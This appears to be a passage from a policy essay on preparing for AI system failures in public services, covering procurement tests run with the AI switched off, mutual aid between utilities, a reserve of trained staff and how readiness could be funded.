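Procurement conditions can keep vendors from underbidding on public contracts by skipping this preparation. A city could require every bidder for its benefits system to show that staff can pay 500 households correctly with the AI switched off. It could hold back 5% of the price until it has seen the demonstration, and repeat the test every year. The contract will cost the city a little more, but the city would otherwise bear much of the cost of a failure.

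Mutual aid costs less than any of these. Power companies in North America already lend one another repair crews after storms, and water utilities have similar networks. Suppose ten utilities each have an independent 5% chance of needing help in a given year. In about 91% of years, at most one will need it, so a small pool of people is enough. But the pool will be useless if all ten lose the same scheduler at once, so mutual aid works best between utilities with different suppliers.

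A public reserve of trained staff could cover that worst case. Estonia has a volunteer force of IT specialists who can help defend computer systems in an emergency, and a government could organise recently retired operators in a similar way. Paying thirty reservists £300 a day to practise for ten days a year would cost £90,000 a year, or £9,000 for each of the ten utilities. No such reserve seems to have run a waterworks. Reservists would need to practise at the plants they might be sent to, because general experience with pumps wouldn't prepare them for a particular plant's problems, such as a valve that sticks.

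Who should pay for readiness depends on who benefits. A tariff suits the waterworks, since the households that pay are the ones that would lose their water. The government has to fund readiness at a benefits office from its own budget, because the people at risk can't pay. A levy on the companies that sell shared systems could reasonably fund a reserve for failures that hit a whole sector, with a higher rate for a supplier that serves most of the sector. A supermarket chain has neither a regulated tariff nor a public buyer, so it will probably have to rely on insurance and its own judgment. If it prepares badly and its system fails, customers can shop elsewhere, unless its rivals bought the same software and have the same failure.
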